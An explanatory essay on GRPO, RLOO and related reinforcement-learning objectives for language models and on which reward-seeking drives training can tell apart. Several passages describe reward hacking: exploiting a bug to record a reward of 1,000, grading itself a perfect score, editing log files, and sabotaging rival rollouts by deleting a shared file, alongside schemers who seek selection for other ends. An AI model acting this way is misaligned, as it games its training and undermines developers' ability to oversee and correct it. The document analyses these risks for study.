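Normalization also puts a limit on the advantage. Let *d* be the amount by which one rollout's reward exceeds the group mean. The other *G* − 1 deviations must add up to −*d*, and their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, at −*d*/(*G* − 1) each. Therefore

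*G*σ² ≥ *d*² + *d*²/(*G* − 1) = *d*² × *G*/(*G* − 1),

which rearranges to

*d*/σ ≤ √(*G* − 1).

A rollout reaches the limit only if it stands above a group of equals. The limit is 2.65 for 8 rollouts, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64. The grader's scale doesn't come into it, so it holds even for a reward with no maximum. (It applies to GRPO with one reward per rollout. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step and adds up the normalized scores of all later steps, and those sums can exceed it.)

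The bug described earlier lets a model write 1,000 where the training program looks up the reward. If one rollout in eight exploits it and the other seven fail with a reward of 0, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a single legitimate pass. RLOO would give it +1,000. If all eight rollouts exploit the bug, both methods give each one an advantage of 0.

A single extreme reward can also change the advantages of the other rollouts in its group. Suppose the reward is 0.3 plus the kernel's speedup, and a group has six kernels that match the reference program (1.3 each), one that is twice as fast (2.3) and one that is 100 times as fast (100.3). The mean is 13.8 and the standard deviation is 32.7, so GRPO gives the fastest kernel an advantage of +2.65, the six ordinary ones −0.38, and the one that doubled the speed −0.35. The kernel that doubled the speed would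 have had the highest advantage in the group without the fastest one, but training now discourages it almost as much as the kernels with no speedup.

### Failures that get a positive advantage

Graded rewards can produce the opposite error. Suppose the calendar reward is the fraction of tests passed, and seven rollouts pass no tests while the eighth passes three. The eighth rollout's function is still broken, but GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as a perfect function would have received in its place.

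Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, measured how often this happens. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to judge code by rating two candidate solutions from 0 to 10, with a reward that depended on how well the ratings matched the truth. In one batch from early in training, with 64 tasks and eight rollouts each, 18% of all rollouts were failures with a positive advantage. Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as acceptable:

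baseline = max(lowest acceptable reward, group mean)

No failure can then get a positive advantage. Once the group's mean rises above the threshold, the baseline rises with it, and training starts to discourage merely acceptable answers when better ones are present. A baseline fixed at the threshold did better than GRPO on tasks unlike the training tasks, but it gave the policy only a weak incentive to prefer the best of the acceptable answers.

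The proof above limits the force of their complaint, because swapping the group mean for a fixed threshold doesn't change the direction of the average update, as long as the program doesn't also divide by σ. If passing three tests earns more than passing none, a program that raises expected reward will tend to make the three-test function more likely when the alternative passes none. The threshold does change individual updates, which matters because real training takes large steps based on a few samples.

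### Groups that teach nothing

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0 under both RLOO and GRPO. If the policy passes a task with probability *p*, and each group has *G* rollouts scored pass/fail, this happens in a fraction *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G* of groups. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% of groups when *p* is 0.5, but 43% when *p* is 0.9. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems and finds that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards.

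*DAPO*, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of tasks on which every rollout was correct kept rising during training, so each batch contained fewer tasks the policy could learn from. The paper's solution, dynamic sampling, discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and samples new tasks until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. Training used groups of 16 rollouts and rewards of 1 and −1, which give the same GRPO advantages as 1 and 0. Adding dynamic sampling to the paper's other changes raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change.

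The filter affects which tasks the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it concentrates training on tasks of medium difficulty, because very hard and very easy tasks usually produce uniform groups, which are discarded. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds a further imbalance within the groups that remain. If the policy passes a task 5% of the time, there is a 70% chance that the other seven rollouts in a failed rollout's group also fail, which makes its advantage 0. Discarding those groups leaves only failures with negative advantages, so the average advantage of a failure becomes about 3.3 times as large in magnitude. The average for successes hardly changes, because a successful rollout is almost never in a uniform group. On hard tasks, dynamic sampling therefore mostly strengthens the pressure away from observed errors.

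A policy that received the maximum reward on every rollout of every task would get no updates from RLOO or GRPO, and with dynamic sampling the training program would never fill a batch.

### Why Dr. GRPO drops the division

The proof about baselines covers subtraction but not division by σ. Dividing by σ scales the whole term, reward included, by a number that differs from task to task, which changes how much each task counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), whose advantage, *R*_*i* − μ, is the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

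For pass/fail rewards, Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that a group's update always points from its failures toward its passes, with a weight that depends on the pass rate *p*. Leaving out constant factors, the weight is *p*(1 − *p*) under Dr. GRPO and √(*p*(1 − *p*)) under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. With eight attempts, one pass gives weights of 0.11 and 0.33, and four passes give 0.25 and 0.50. A task with one pass therefore counts 44% as much as an evenly split one under Dr. GRPO and 66% as much under GRPO. This explains how *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* can criticize GRPO for giving extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks while Yu and colleagues criticize it for concentrating on tasks of medium difficulty. Medium tasks get the most weight under both methods, but their advantage is smaller under GRPO.

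*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that dividing by a very small σ can make the updates unstable. But in a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick on 6,000 artificial tasks, GRPO improved the policy on the hardest tasks while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled. Some of the difference between the methods is step size. The standard deviations in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) imply that, for a group with a single success, dropping the division makes the advantages three times smaller with 8 rollouts and eight times smaller with 64.

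Dr. GRPO also removes the original GRPO's division by the number of tokens in each rollout. That division spreads the penalty for a wrong answer across its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less. When *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared the methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's answers kept getting longer even as its reward leveled off. With both divisions removed, the wrong answers were much shorter.

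### What developers use

GRPO became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and many open reasoning models have since adopted or modified it. Gong and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe it as widely adopted for training reasoning models and agents. But the name is now used loosely. Gong and colleagues include Dr. GRPO among "GRPO-type" algorithms, and the version they analyze subtracts the leave-one-out mean and doesn't divide by σ. So if a developer says it used a GRPO-type method, we can infer that the program compared rewards within groups, but not that the advantages stayed below √(*G* − 1).

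## Whether the normalized training objective has a maximum

With pass/fail rewards, the quantity that the common methods increase has a maximum, even though the baseline rises as the policy improves. The rising baseline means that a reward that once gave a large advantage later gives a small one, which can make training seem to have no end point.

### The function behind each method

Let *p* be the probability that the policy passes a given task. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods have the same kind of average effect. They move the policy in the direction that increases *h*(*p*), averaged over the training tasks, where *h* is a function that rises with *p*. The average update for one task is

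*h*′(*p*) ∇*p*,

so the slope *h*′(*p*) sets how strongly the method pushes on a task with pass rate *p*.

For plain REINFORCE, *h* has a slope of 1 everywhere, so *h*(*p*) = *p*. The same holds for RLOO, because the baseline it subtracts leaves the average update unchanged. In rejection sampling, the program samples several answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the policy to reproduce the rest. Averaging over only the correct answers divides the gradient by *p*, so the slope is 1/*p* and *h* is the logarithm of *p*.

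GRPO takes a few more steps. A pass/fail reward has mean *p* and standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In a very large group, the sample mean and standard deviation match these values, so the average update is

E[(*R* − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) × ∇log π(*y*)].

The denominator is the same for every rollout of the task, so it can move outside the average. The −*p* contributes nothing, by the proof about baselines. The remaining average, E[*R* ∇log π(*y*)], is the gradient of the expected reward, which is ∇*p*. The update is therefore

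∇*p* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

and the function whose slope is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) is 2 arcsin √*p*. The arcsine of √*p* is the angle whose sine is √*p*. It rises from 0 to 90 degrees as *p* goes from 0 to 1, and it can go no higher. Thrampoulidis and colleagues reached the same result independently.

Davis and Recht also mention a variant of GRPO that divides by the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), instead of the standard deviation. Its *h* is close to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of passing. The table compares the four, with GRPO's function rescaled so that its highest value is 1:

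| Method | *h*(*p*) | Highest value | Gain from *p* = 0.98 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | *p* | 1 | 0.010 |
| Rejection sampling | log *p* | 0 | 0.010 |
| GRPO | (2/π) arcsin √*p* | 1 | 0.027 |
| Division by the variance | log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | None | 0.70 |

The first three training objectives have a ceiling, but the fourth does not. GRPO's slope also grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, but slowly enough that the remaining gain is finite. A policy at *p* = 0.99 could add only another 0.064 to GRPO's rescaled function. Under the log-odds function, each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about 2.3, however rare failures already are. If a program divided by a power of the standard deviation, the objective would have a ceiling for any power below 2. Dividing by the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, therefore uses the smallest power that removes the ceiling.

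Even then, the ceiling disappears only in the limit of very large groups. Davis and Recht give an exact formula for *h* at any group size. Applied to division by the variance with *G* rollouts, it makes the total rise in *h* between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 equal to

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*G* − 1)).

The sum is about 5.2 for groups of 8 and 9.5 for groups of 64. It keeps growing with the group size, but the maximum is finite for any group size a developer can use.

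These results describe the average update when the program takes one step per batch of rollouts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that the results become approximate when the program takes several steps per batch, because PPO-style clipping then takes effect.

### What happens to updates near the top

The earlier policy with two possible answers and a single log-odds parameter shows how the updates fade. For that policy ∇*p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the average updates are:

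| Method | *p* = 0.5, very large groups | *p* = 0.99, very large groups | *p* = 0.99, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| Division by the variance | 1 | 1 | 0.077 |

With very large groups, dividing by the variance pushes as hard at *p* = 0.99 as at *p* = 0.5, and the push would never weaken. With groups of 8, however, about 92% of groups at *p* = 0.99 contain only passes and produce no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a pass rate of 95%, a group of 8 produces on average only 54% of the update that the arcsine formula for GRPO predicts, and that it takes a group of 69 rollouts to reach 95% of it. As a policy improves, more of its tasks reach these high pass rates.

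The objective can therefore be bounded even when the training signal is entirely relative. GRPO scores each rollout only against its group, so when every rollout in the group passes, every advantage is zero. An occasional failure still gets a large negative advantage, but failures become rarer as *p* rises, so the average update shrinks. A typical policy gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so *p* approaches 1 without reaching it.

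The choice of tasks can also change *h*. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) shows that if training concentrates on tasks near a chosen pass rate, GRPO approximately increases the number of tasks whose pass rate exceeds that level, which can be no higher than the total number of tasks. Dynamic sampling only rescales the objective, because the groups it discards would have contributed nothing.

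### One end state, many policies

Davis and Recht observe that for a sufficiently expressive model, the best possible outcome is the same for every increasing *h*: all the probability goes on correct answers, for every task. They compare choosing *h* to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which lead to the same boundary when the data can be separated perfectly.

A model with limited capacity may have to trade tasks off against each other, and the choice of *h* then affects which tasks it improves. Suppose it can raise its pass rate either from 0.98 to 0.99 on one task or from 0.50 to 0.55 on another. The second change increases the plain REINFORCE objective five times as much as the first. It also increases the GRPO objective slightly more (0.032 against 0.027), but the first change increases the log-odds objective more (0.70 against 0.20). Training on a log-odds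 objective could therefore keep using capacity on tasks that the policy almost always passes.

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many policies reach the maximum by being correct every time. One might always write the same merging function and another might vary its approach, but both have an expected reward of 1, so the objective ranks them equally.

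Developers can also build objectives whose maximum is at a pass rate below 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues add to GRPO's objective a bonus for uncertainty about whether the policy will pass. If the weight on the bonus is below about 1.5, the maximum is still at *p* = 1. With a larger weight, the maximum moves to a lower pass rate, so a policy that always passes scores worse than one that sometimes fails.

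### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Many training programs subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

E[*R*] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over rollouts from the policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is

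π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for *R*(*y*) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at π = π\*, and its value there is β log *Z*.

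With a pass/fail reward, the optimal policy's odds of passing are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(1/β). If the reference policy passes the calendar task 30% of the time, the optimal policy passes 54% of the time with β = 1 and 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the optimal pass rate is always below 1 if the reference policy sometimes fails. The penalty also removes the plateau. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks, the optimum approaches a mixture of the reference policy's correct answers in their original proportions. He argues that real models can't represent that mixture exactly and tend to collapse onto a few correct answers.

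If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalized optimum changes the relative probability of two rollouts by at most a factor of e^(1/β). If the reward is unbounded, there may be no optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for an optimum to exist: the number of possible outputs is finite or the reward has an upper limit. For an example with no optimum, suppose the reward is a kernel's speedup and the reference policy produces a speedup of *n* with probability 1/2^*n* for every positive whole number *n*. A policy that always produced a speedup of *n* would get a reward of *n* and a penalty of 0.69β*n*. With β = 1, the reward minus the penalty is 0.31*n*, which grows without limit as *n* increases. Real rollouts have limited length, so an optimum exists, but it may be far beyond anything that training finds.

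GRPO weighs the penalty against advantages instead of raw rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes training in rounds, each of which finds the best policy for the advantages computed from the previous one. The gap between the advantages of a pass and a failure is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 2 at *p* = 0.5 and about 10 at *p* = 0.99, so the same β restrains the policy less as it improves. With β = 1 and a reference pass rate of 30%, Mroueh's formula gives pass rates of 79%, 83% and 86% after the first three rounds and over 99.9% after the ninth. Raw rewards with the same β would have stopped at 54%. Normalization here raises the pass rate at which training levels off, but that rate is still below 100%.

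Actual training falls well short of these limits. Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with β = 0.1, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% over one pass through the data. Some recent methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes, as Matrenok and colleagues note, and the plateau then returns.

### Rewards with more than two values

Davis and Recht's result depends on pass/fail rewards. With other rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction of the average update as well as its size. *GradAlign* (2026) proves this with a policy that chooses among three actions in groups of two. Suppose the actions earn 0, 1 and 10, and the policy chooses each a third of the time. The middle action earns less than the average of 3.67, so plain REINFORCE makes it less likely. In a group of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference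 between the rewards. The middle action earns more than one alternative and less than the other, so its average advantage is 0 and the first update leaves its probability unchanged.

Normalization also can't give the reward a maximum if it doesn't already have one. If the reward is a kernel's speedup, GRPO never gives an advantage above √(*G* − 1) in a group of *G* kernels, but a kernel that is faster than the rest of its group always gets a positive advantage. A policy that kept finding faster kernels would keep receiving updates of ordinary size, and the advantages wouldn't show how much faster the kernels could get.

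### Win rates against the policy's own outputs

Some developers score a response by how often a judge prefers it to another response. If the opposing response comes from a fixed policy, the score means the same thing throughout training and can't exceed 1. In self-play, the opposing response comes from the current policy or a recent version of it. A policy playing against itself has an average win rate of exactly 0.5, however good it is, because every win for one copy is a loss for the other.

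*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) trains a policy in rounds against the previous round's policy. The ideal update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × its win rate against that policy), for some constant η, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This has the same form as the penalized optimum above, except that the reference policy is replaced every round. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, each round can change the relative probabilities of responses by only a limited factor, but these changes accumulate over rounds.

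Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and people prefer A 70% of the time. A's win rate is then always 0.2 higher than B's, whatever mix of the two the opponent plays. With η = 5, each round multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7, and a policy that starts at 50% A reaches 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99% over five rounds. Its self-play score, the win rate against its predecessor, falls from 0.546 after the first round to 0.502 after the fifth, while its win rate against the fixed starting policy climbs toward 0.6, the most any policy could achieve.

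Such training ends at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can raise its win rate by changing alone. *RSPO* (2025) describes the setup as a game in which one player tries to maximize its win rate and the other tries to minimize it. Both players face the same judge, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. In the example above, the equilibrium policy always gives response A.

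Preferences can also form a cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, no single response is best. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, and every response wins half of its comparisons against that mixture. Training may circle this equilibrium without settling, since favoring A makes C more successful, and favoring C makes B more successful. The guarantee in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* therefore covers the average of the policies from all rounds. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method in which the last policy converges to the equilibrium.

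With a finite set of responses, an equilibrium always exists. If every response had a better one, as the Bradley–Terry formula allows, training could continue without ever reaching an equilibrium. A researcher could not tell the two cases apart from the score alone, since the policy's win rate against itself would be 0.5 in both.

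## Which drives training can and cannot tell apart

A training objective with a maximum need not produce a policy whose drive has a maximum, because the objective ranks policies by score, and policies with quite different drives can score equally well.

The reward also never appears in the policy's input. On the calendar task, the training program uses the 1 or 0 from the hidden tests only after the rollout ends. The policy then begins the next rollout with slightly different parameters and no memory of the last one.

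### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained this way need not want reward. In his example, a person trains an AI to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is trash in front of me, grab it". If the AI later learns what the button does, nothing in its training has given it a reason to want to press it, since doing so would only make it more inclined to press it again. Its past decisions were about trash, so the presses strengthened its concern with trash. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could make the AI care less about trash.

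Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected humans for spreading their genes without producing humans who aim at that. Selection for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward under certain conditions, but Turner argues that those conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

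Turner says an agent can become a reward seeker if it already chooses actions by thinking about reward and those actions succeed, because training then strengthens the thoughts about reward too. He limits his argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some algorithms do choose actions by calculating which will bring the most reward, but language-model training mostly uses policy-gradient methods. PPO's value model predicts reward, but the policy doesn't use those predictions when generating text.

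### What language models know about graders

Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about unit tests, examiners and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. On the calendar task, it might reason that the hidden tests probably include an empty calendar, handle that case, and pass. The update then makes both the code and the reasoning about tests more probable, which is the route to reward seeking that Turner described. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* notes that the reasoning about graders mentioned earlier appeared without special prompting.

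Turner has since withdrawn his argument that agents would learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one.

AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that reward is a natural concept for a model to adopt as a goal, because it is abstract, depends on the details of the training algorithm, and has no clear meaning once training is over. The policy also never observes it during an episode. Ngo compares reward to genetic fitness, which humans find harder to care about than their children, whom they can see. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied that models will understand reward during training, whereas humans didn't understand genes while they evolved. He added that a deployed model can estimate how much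 reward its work would get if developers used it for training. He also argued that because graders make mistakes, a model that cares only about the task will earn less reward than one that cares about the grader's judgment.

Ngo's doubt matters for whether the drive has a maximum. If concrete goals are easier to learn, a model is more likely to end up with the goal of passing all the tests, which has a maximum, than the goal of getting a large reward. Ngo also mentions that a drive for reward might generalize into a goal of getting the highest proportion of the possible reward. A model with that goal might tamper with its training once, get a perfect score and stop. He didn't think this version was particularly likely.

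### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a way to compare such possibilities. They call a computation that influences a model's actions a cognitive pattern. A pattern gains influence when it leads to actions that training reinforces. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some result, such as reward or a closing bracket. The term describes how the model behaves and doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a human desire. They predict which motivations a model will end up with by considering how much each would cause training to strengthen it and how likely it was to form.

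In the main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that wants only to pass the correct tests does well, but it could earn more by also passing tests that contain mistakes and by producing what the reward model scores highly. Another agent wants a high number in the log files where developers record the reward. It does as well as a reward seeker as long as its best option is to pass tests. If it learns to edit the log files, it no longer does as well, because the training program doesn't use the edited numbers.

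Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could earn the most reinforcement in this example:

- Fitness seekers want to be selected by training, or want something that closely causes selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else in the long run and seek selection as a means to it.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model, that together produce high-scoring behavior.

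A single general motivation has an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where a collection of narrow motivations may not include one that fits. But narrow motivations take less reasoning to apply, and they may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

Training doesn't necessarily select the motivation that would score best, because in practice it stops well short of perfect behavior and can't reinforce a hack the policy never tries. Motivations also differ in intensity, in that some push for as much of a result as possible, while others only lead to more of it than usual. Mallen (2026), in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the approach leaves out what happens when models reflect on their own aims, which might matter most.

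The behavioral selection model sorts motivations mainly by what they aim at. Whether a drive has a maximum depends instead on how much the policy values further amounts of the same thing. Two policies can both aim at reward, but one may place no value on reward above 1 while the other values every increase. If they act alike in training, the behavioral selection model gives no reason to expect one over the other.

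### Five drives compared

The table compares five drives on the calendar task, where the reward is the fraction of tests passed. Rival rollouts are the other attempts in the same group.

| Drive | On an ordinary task | After reaching the top score | If it can affect rival rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-score: wants full marks | Tries to pass all ten tests | Has nothing more to seek | Leaves them alone |
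| Open-ended: wants more reward, whatever the amount | Tries to pass all ten tests | Looks for a way to get more than 1 | Leaves them alone |
| Baseline-relative: wants to beat expectations or other attempts | Tries to pass all ten tests | Wants a lower baseline | Makes them fail |
| Good enough to pass: wants an acceptable score | Stops when it expects an acceptable score | Has nothing more to seek | Leaves them alone |
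| Wants its own actions reinforced | Tries to pass all ten tests | Depends on whether this wish has a ceiling | Leaves them alone if it counts reward, makes them fail if it counts advantage |

With a pass/fail grader, the only acceptable score is also the top score, so "good enough to pass" and the bounded-score drive coincide.

The last drive is based on what Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls a return-on-the-action seeker. With each action, such a model seeks only that action's return, the discounted rewards that follow it. Mallen chose the return because basic policy-gradient training reinforces an action in proportion to it. When training subtracts a baseline from the return, reinforcement is instead proportional to the difference, called the advantage. A model that wanted the reinforcement itself and understood the training method would therefore want a high advantage, so its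 drive would be baseline-relative.

If there is a single reward at the end and no discounting, every action has the same return, so a return-on-the-action seeker acts just like a model that seeks reward for the whole episode. Training can separate the two when rewards arrive at several points. *Kevin* uses four turns and multiplies later scores by 0.4 per turn of delay. Suppose the model can either write a kernel that scores 2.3 on every turn, or spend the first turn on groundwork that scores 0 and leads to 3.3 on each of the other three. The groundwork gives the higher total score, 9.9 against 9.2. But the first turn's return is about 2.1 with the groundwork and 3.7 without it, so training favors skipping the groundwork, which is what a return-on-the-action seeker would do.

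Mallen notes that training can also separate drives by accident. PPO limits how far an update can move each action's probability, which may give different actions in an episode slightly different incentives.

### Why beating the baseline looks like scoring high

Consider one rollout in a group under RLOO, where the baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts. The other rollouts normally run separately, so nothing the policy does in this one can change their rewards. For any action *a*,

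E[advantage | *a*] = E[reward | *a*] − E[average reward of the others].

The last term is the same for every action. Whichever action has the highest expected reward therefore also has the highest expected advantage.

Suppose the policy can test its calendar function carefully, with a 90% chance of passing, or hand in its first draft, with a 60% chance. If the other rollouts pass half the time, the expected advantages are 0.4 and 0.1. If they pass 95% of the time, the expected advantages are −0.05 and −0.35. Careful testing is better by 0.3 in both cases. A model that wants to beat the other rollouts and a model that wants a high score would both test carefully, so they would earn the same rewards and advantages.

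The conclusion also holds under GRPO when rewards are pass/fail. A pass gets a higher advantage than a failure whatever rewards the other rollouts get, so the action most likely to pass has the highest expected advantage.

Graded rewards are an exception. Suppose a safe way to speed up a kernel always earns 2, while a risky way earns 30 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky way earns more on average (3 against 2), so RLOO favors it. Under GRPO, a single risky rollout among seven safe ones gets an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails. Its average advantage is about −2.1, so training discourages it. A drive for high GRPO advantage would therefore favor the safe way, while a drive for the highest average reward would favor the risky one. But choosing the safe way doesn't identify a baseline-relative drive, because a drive for reward that levels off as reward increases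 would also favor it.

PPO's value model updates its prediction as the rollout proceeds, so a policy that wanted a large total advantage would have a reason to lower the later predictions. In the earlier two-step example, the predictions were 0.5 and then 0.8, and the advantages with λ = 1 were 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the policy adds a pessimistic comment to its draft that lowers the second prediction to 0.3 without affecting the code. The second step's advantage rises to 0.7, but the comment is part of the first step, whose advantage is still 0.5, so training gives the comment no extra reinforcement. With λ = 0, training would discourage the comment, because the first step's advantage would drop from 0.3 to −0.2.

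### Why the top score hides what lies beyond it

Let *u*(*R*) be the value that a model places on a reward of *R*. On a pass/fail task, an action with probability *p* of passing is worth

*u*(0) + *p* × (*u*(1) − *u*(0))

to the model. As long as it prefers 1 to 0, it will choose the action with the highest *p*. The value it would place on a reward of 2 or 1,000 appears nowhere in the formula, so it can't affect any choice between actions that earn 0 or 1. This is why the two models in the earlier example, one wanting full marks and the other as much reward as possible, act alike throughout training.

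Graded rewards provide some information about *u* between 0 and 1. A model that prefers a guaranteed 0.5 to a 60% chance of 1 earns less on average than one that takes the chance, so training on raw rewards favors valuing reward in proportion to its amount. *u* should therefore look like a straight line between 0 and 1. Beyond 1, the line could keep rising or turn flat, and training rewards both versions equally. A network might learn the rising line because it has no bend to represent, though a network that represents its score as the share of tests passed would not need to represent anything beyond 100%.

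Letting the model set its own reward doesn't help tell drives apart if the reward scale stops at 1. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes such a setup.

In this 2025 paper, the model writes an answer and grades it from 0 to 1, and the grade becomes its reward. The model therefore earns the most by always writing 1, even when an honest grade would be lower. A model that treats reward as having a maximum and a model that treats it as unlimited would both write 1, because neither can write anything higher.

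Training can tell the two drives apart if the policy ever finds a way to score above the intended maximum of 1. Suppose seven rollouts of the calendar task pass honestly, and the eighth uses the bug described earlier to record a reward of 1,000. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65 and each honest pass −0.38. Training then discourages scoring 1 and reinforces scoring higher, which favors the open-ended drive. Developers have good reason to fix such bugs, and once they do, the training data again contains no rewards above 1.

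Developers can also test for the difference outside training. *Fitness-Seekers* describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its training process inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. If the model could write any number, one seeking a bounded score might write 1, while one seeking an open-ended score might write the largest number that fits. But the model may not believe the offer, and Mallen warns that training against the results could simply teach it not to believe such offers.

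Two drives that earn equal reward aren't necessarily equally likely to form. The update depends on the network's internal computations as well as its behavior, so two models that act alike can change in different ways. Mallen and Shlegeris class such influences as "implicit priors", along with pretraining and any tendency of networks toward simple or fast computations. These could favor one drive over the other.

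### Training setups that could separate the drives

With a length penalty, a policy can still increase its reward after it passes every test. Suppose all eight rollouts pass under the earlier penalty of 0.0001 for each piece of text. Seven use 2,000 pieces and earn 0.8, while the eighth uses 1,000 and earns 0.9. GRPO gives the shorter rollout an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. Training therefore selects against a policy that aims only to pass, since it has no reason to be brief. But a policy that aims for a reward of exactly 1 also keeps shortening its answers, because the penalty keeps every passing rollout below 1. So the penalty doesn't show whether the remaining policies would aim for more than 1.

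Length penalties can also work against an open-ended drive. After passing all the visible tests, an open-ended model might generate another thousand tokens looking for extra reward that doesn't exist. A bounded-score model would submit its work and receive a smaller penalty. This difference disappears once the open-ended model learns that there is no extra reward to find, because it then submits at the same point.

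Training may distinguish the drives by how much effort they produce, even without an explicit penalty. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that a wish for reward may keep a model working after its code has failed for the tenth time, and that a model with most of its reward guaranteed might give up sooner. The model might have learned this laziness from human text. Training would then favor any drive that keeps a model working when success is uncertain, which every drive in the table can do except possibly "good enough to pass". Persistence on a hard task shows that a model values passing more than it dislikes the effort, but it is little evidence of what the model would do after passing. Mallen worries, however, that training a satiated model to work harder could cause "hedonic adaptation", so that it would no longer be content with rewards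 that are easy to provide.

Training selects more strongly against low ceilings when a task has no obvious finishing point. If a kernel's reward is 0.3 plus its speedup, a model that is content with doubling the speed earns 2.3, and a model that keeps going until the kernel is five times as fast earns 5.3, so training favors the second model. But training can't distinguish a model whose ceiling is above the rewards it reaches from a model with no ceiling. If no training rollout achieves a speedup above 120, a model that would be content with 200 behaves like one that would never be content. A model might also want the fastest kernel possible on the hardware, which is a goal with a limit even if nobody knows what the limit is.

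Mallen and Shlegeris argue that training strengthens widely applicable motivations, which could also favor the open-ended drive when a model trains on many such tasks. "Get more reward" applies equally to calendar and kernel tasks, whereas a bounded-score model has to work out what counts as full marks for each one. But many developers cap the reward for speed, as in the four-level design described earlier. "Get full marks" is then just as general, so the argument no longer favors the open-ended drive.

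Shared environments most clearly separate a baseline-relative drive from the others. Suppose eight rollouts of the calendar task run on one machine, and one deletes a file that the other seven need, so it passes and they fail. Its advantage is +1 under RLOO and +2.65 under GRPO. If all eight had passed, every advantage would have been 0. The group's average reward falls from 1 to 0.125, but training makes the sabotage more likely. The proof that baselines don't change the average update fails here because the baseline depends on what the rollout did.

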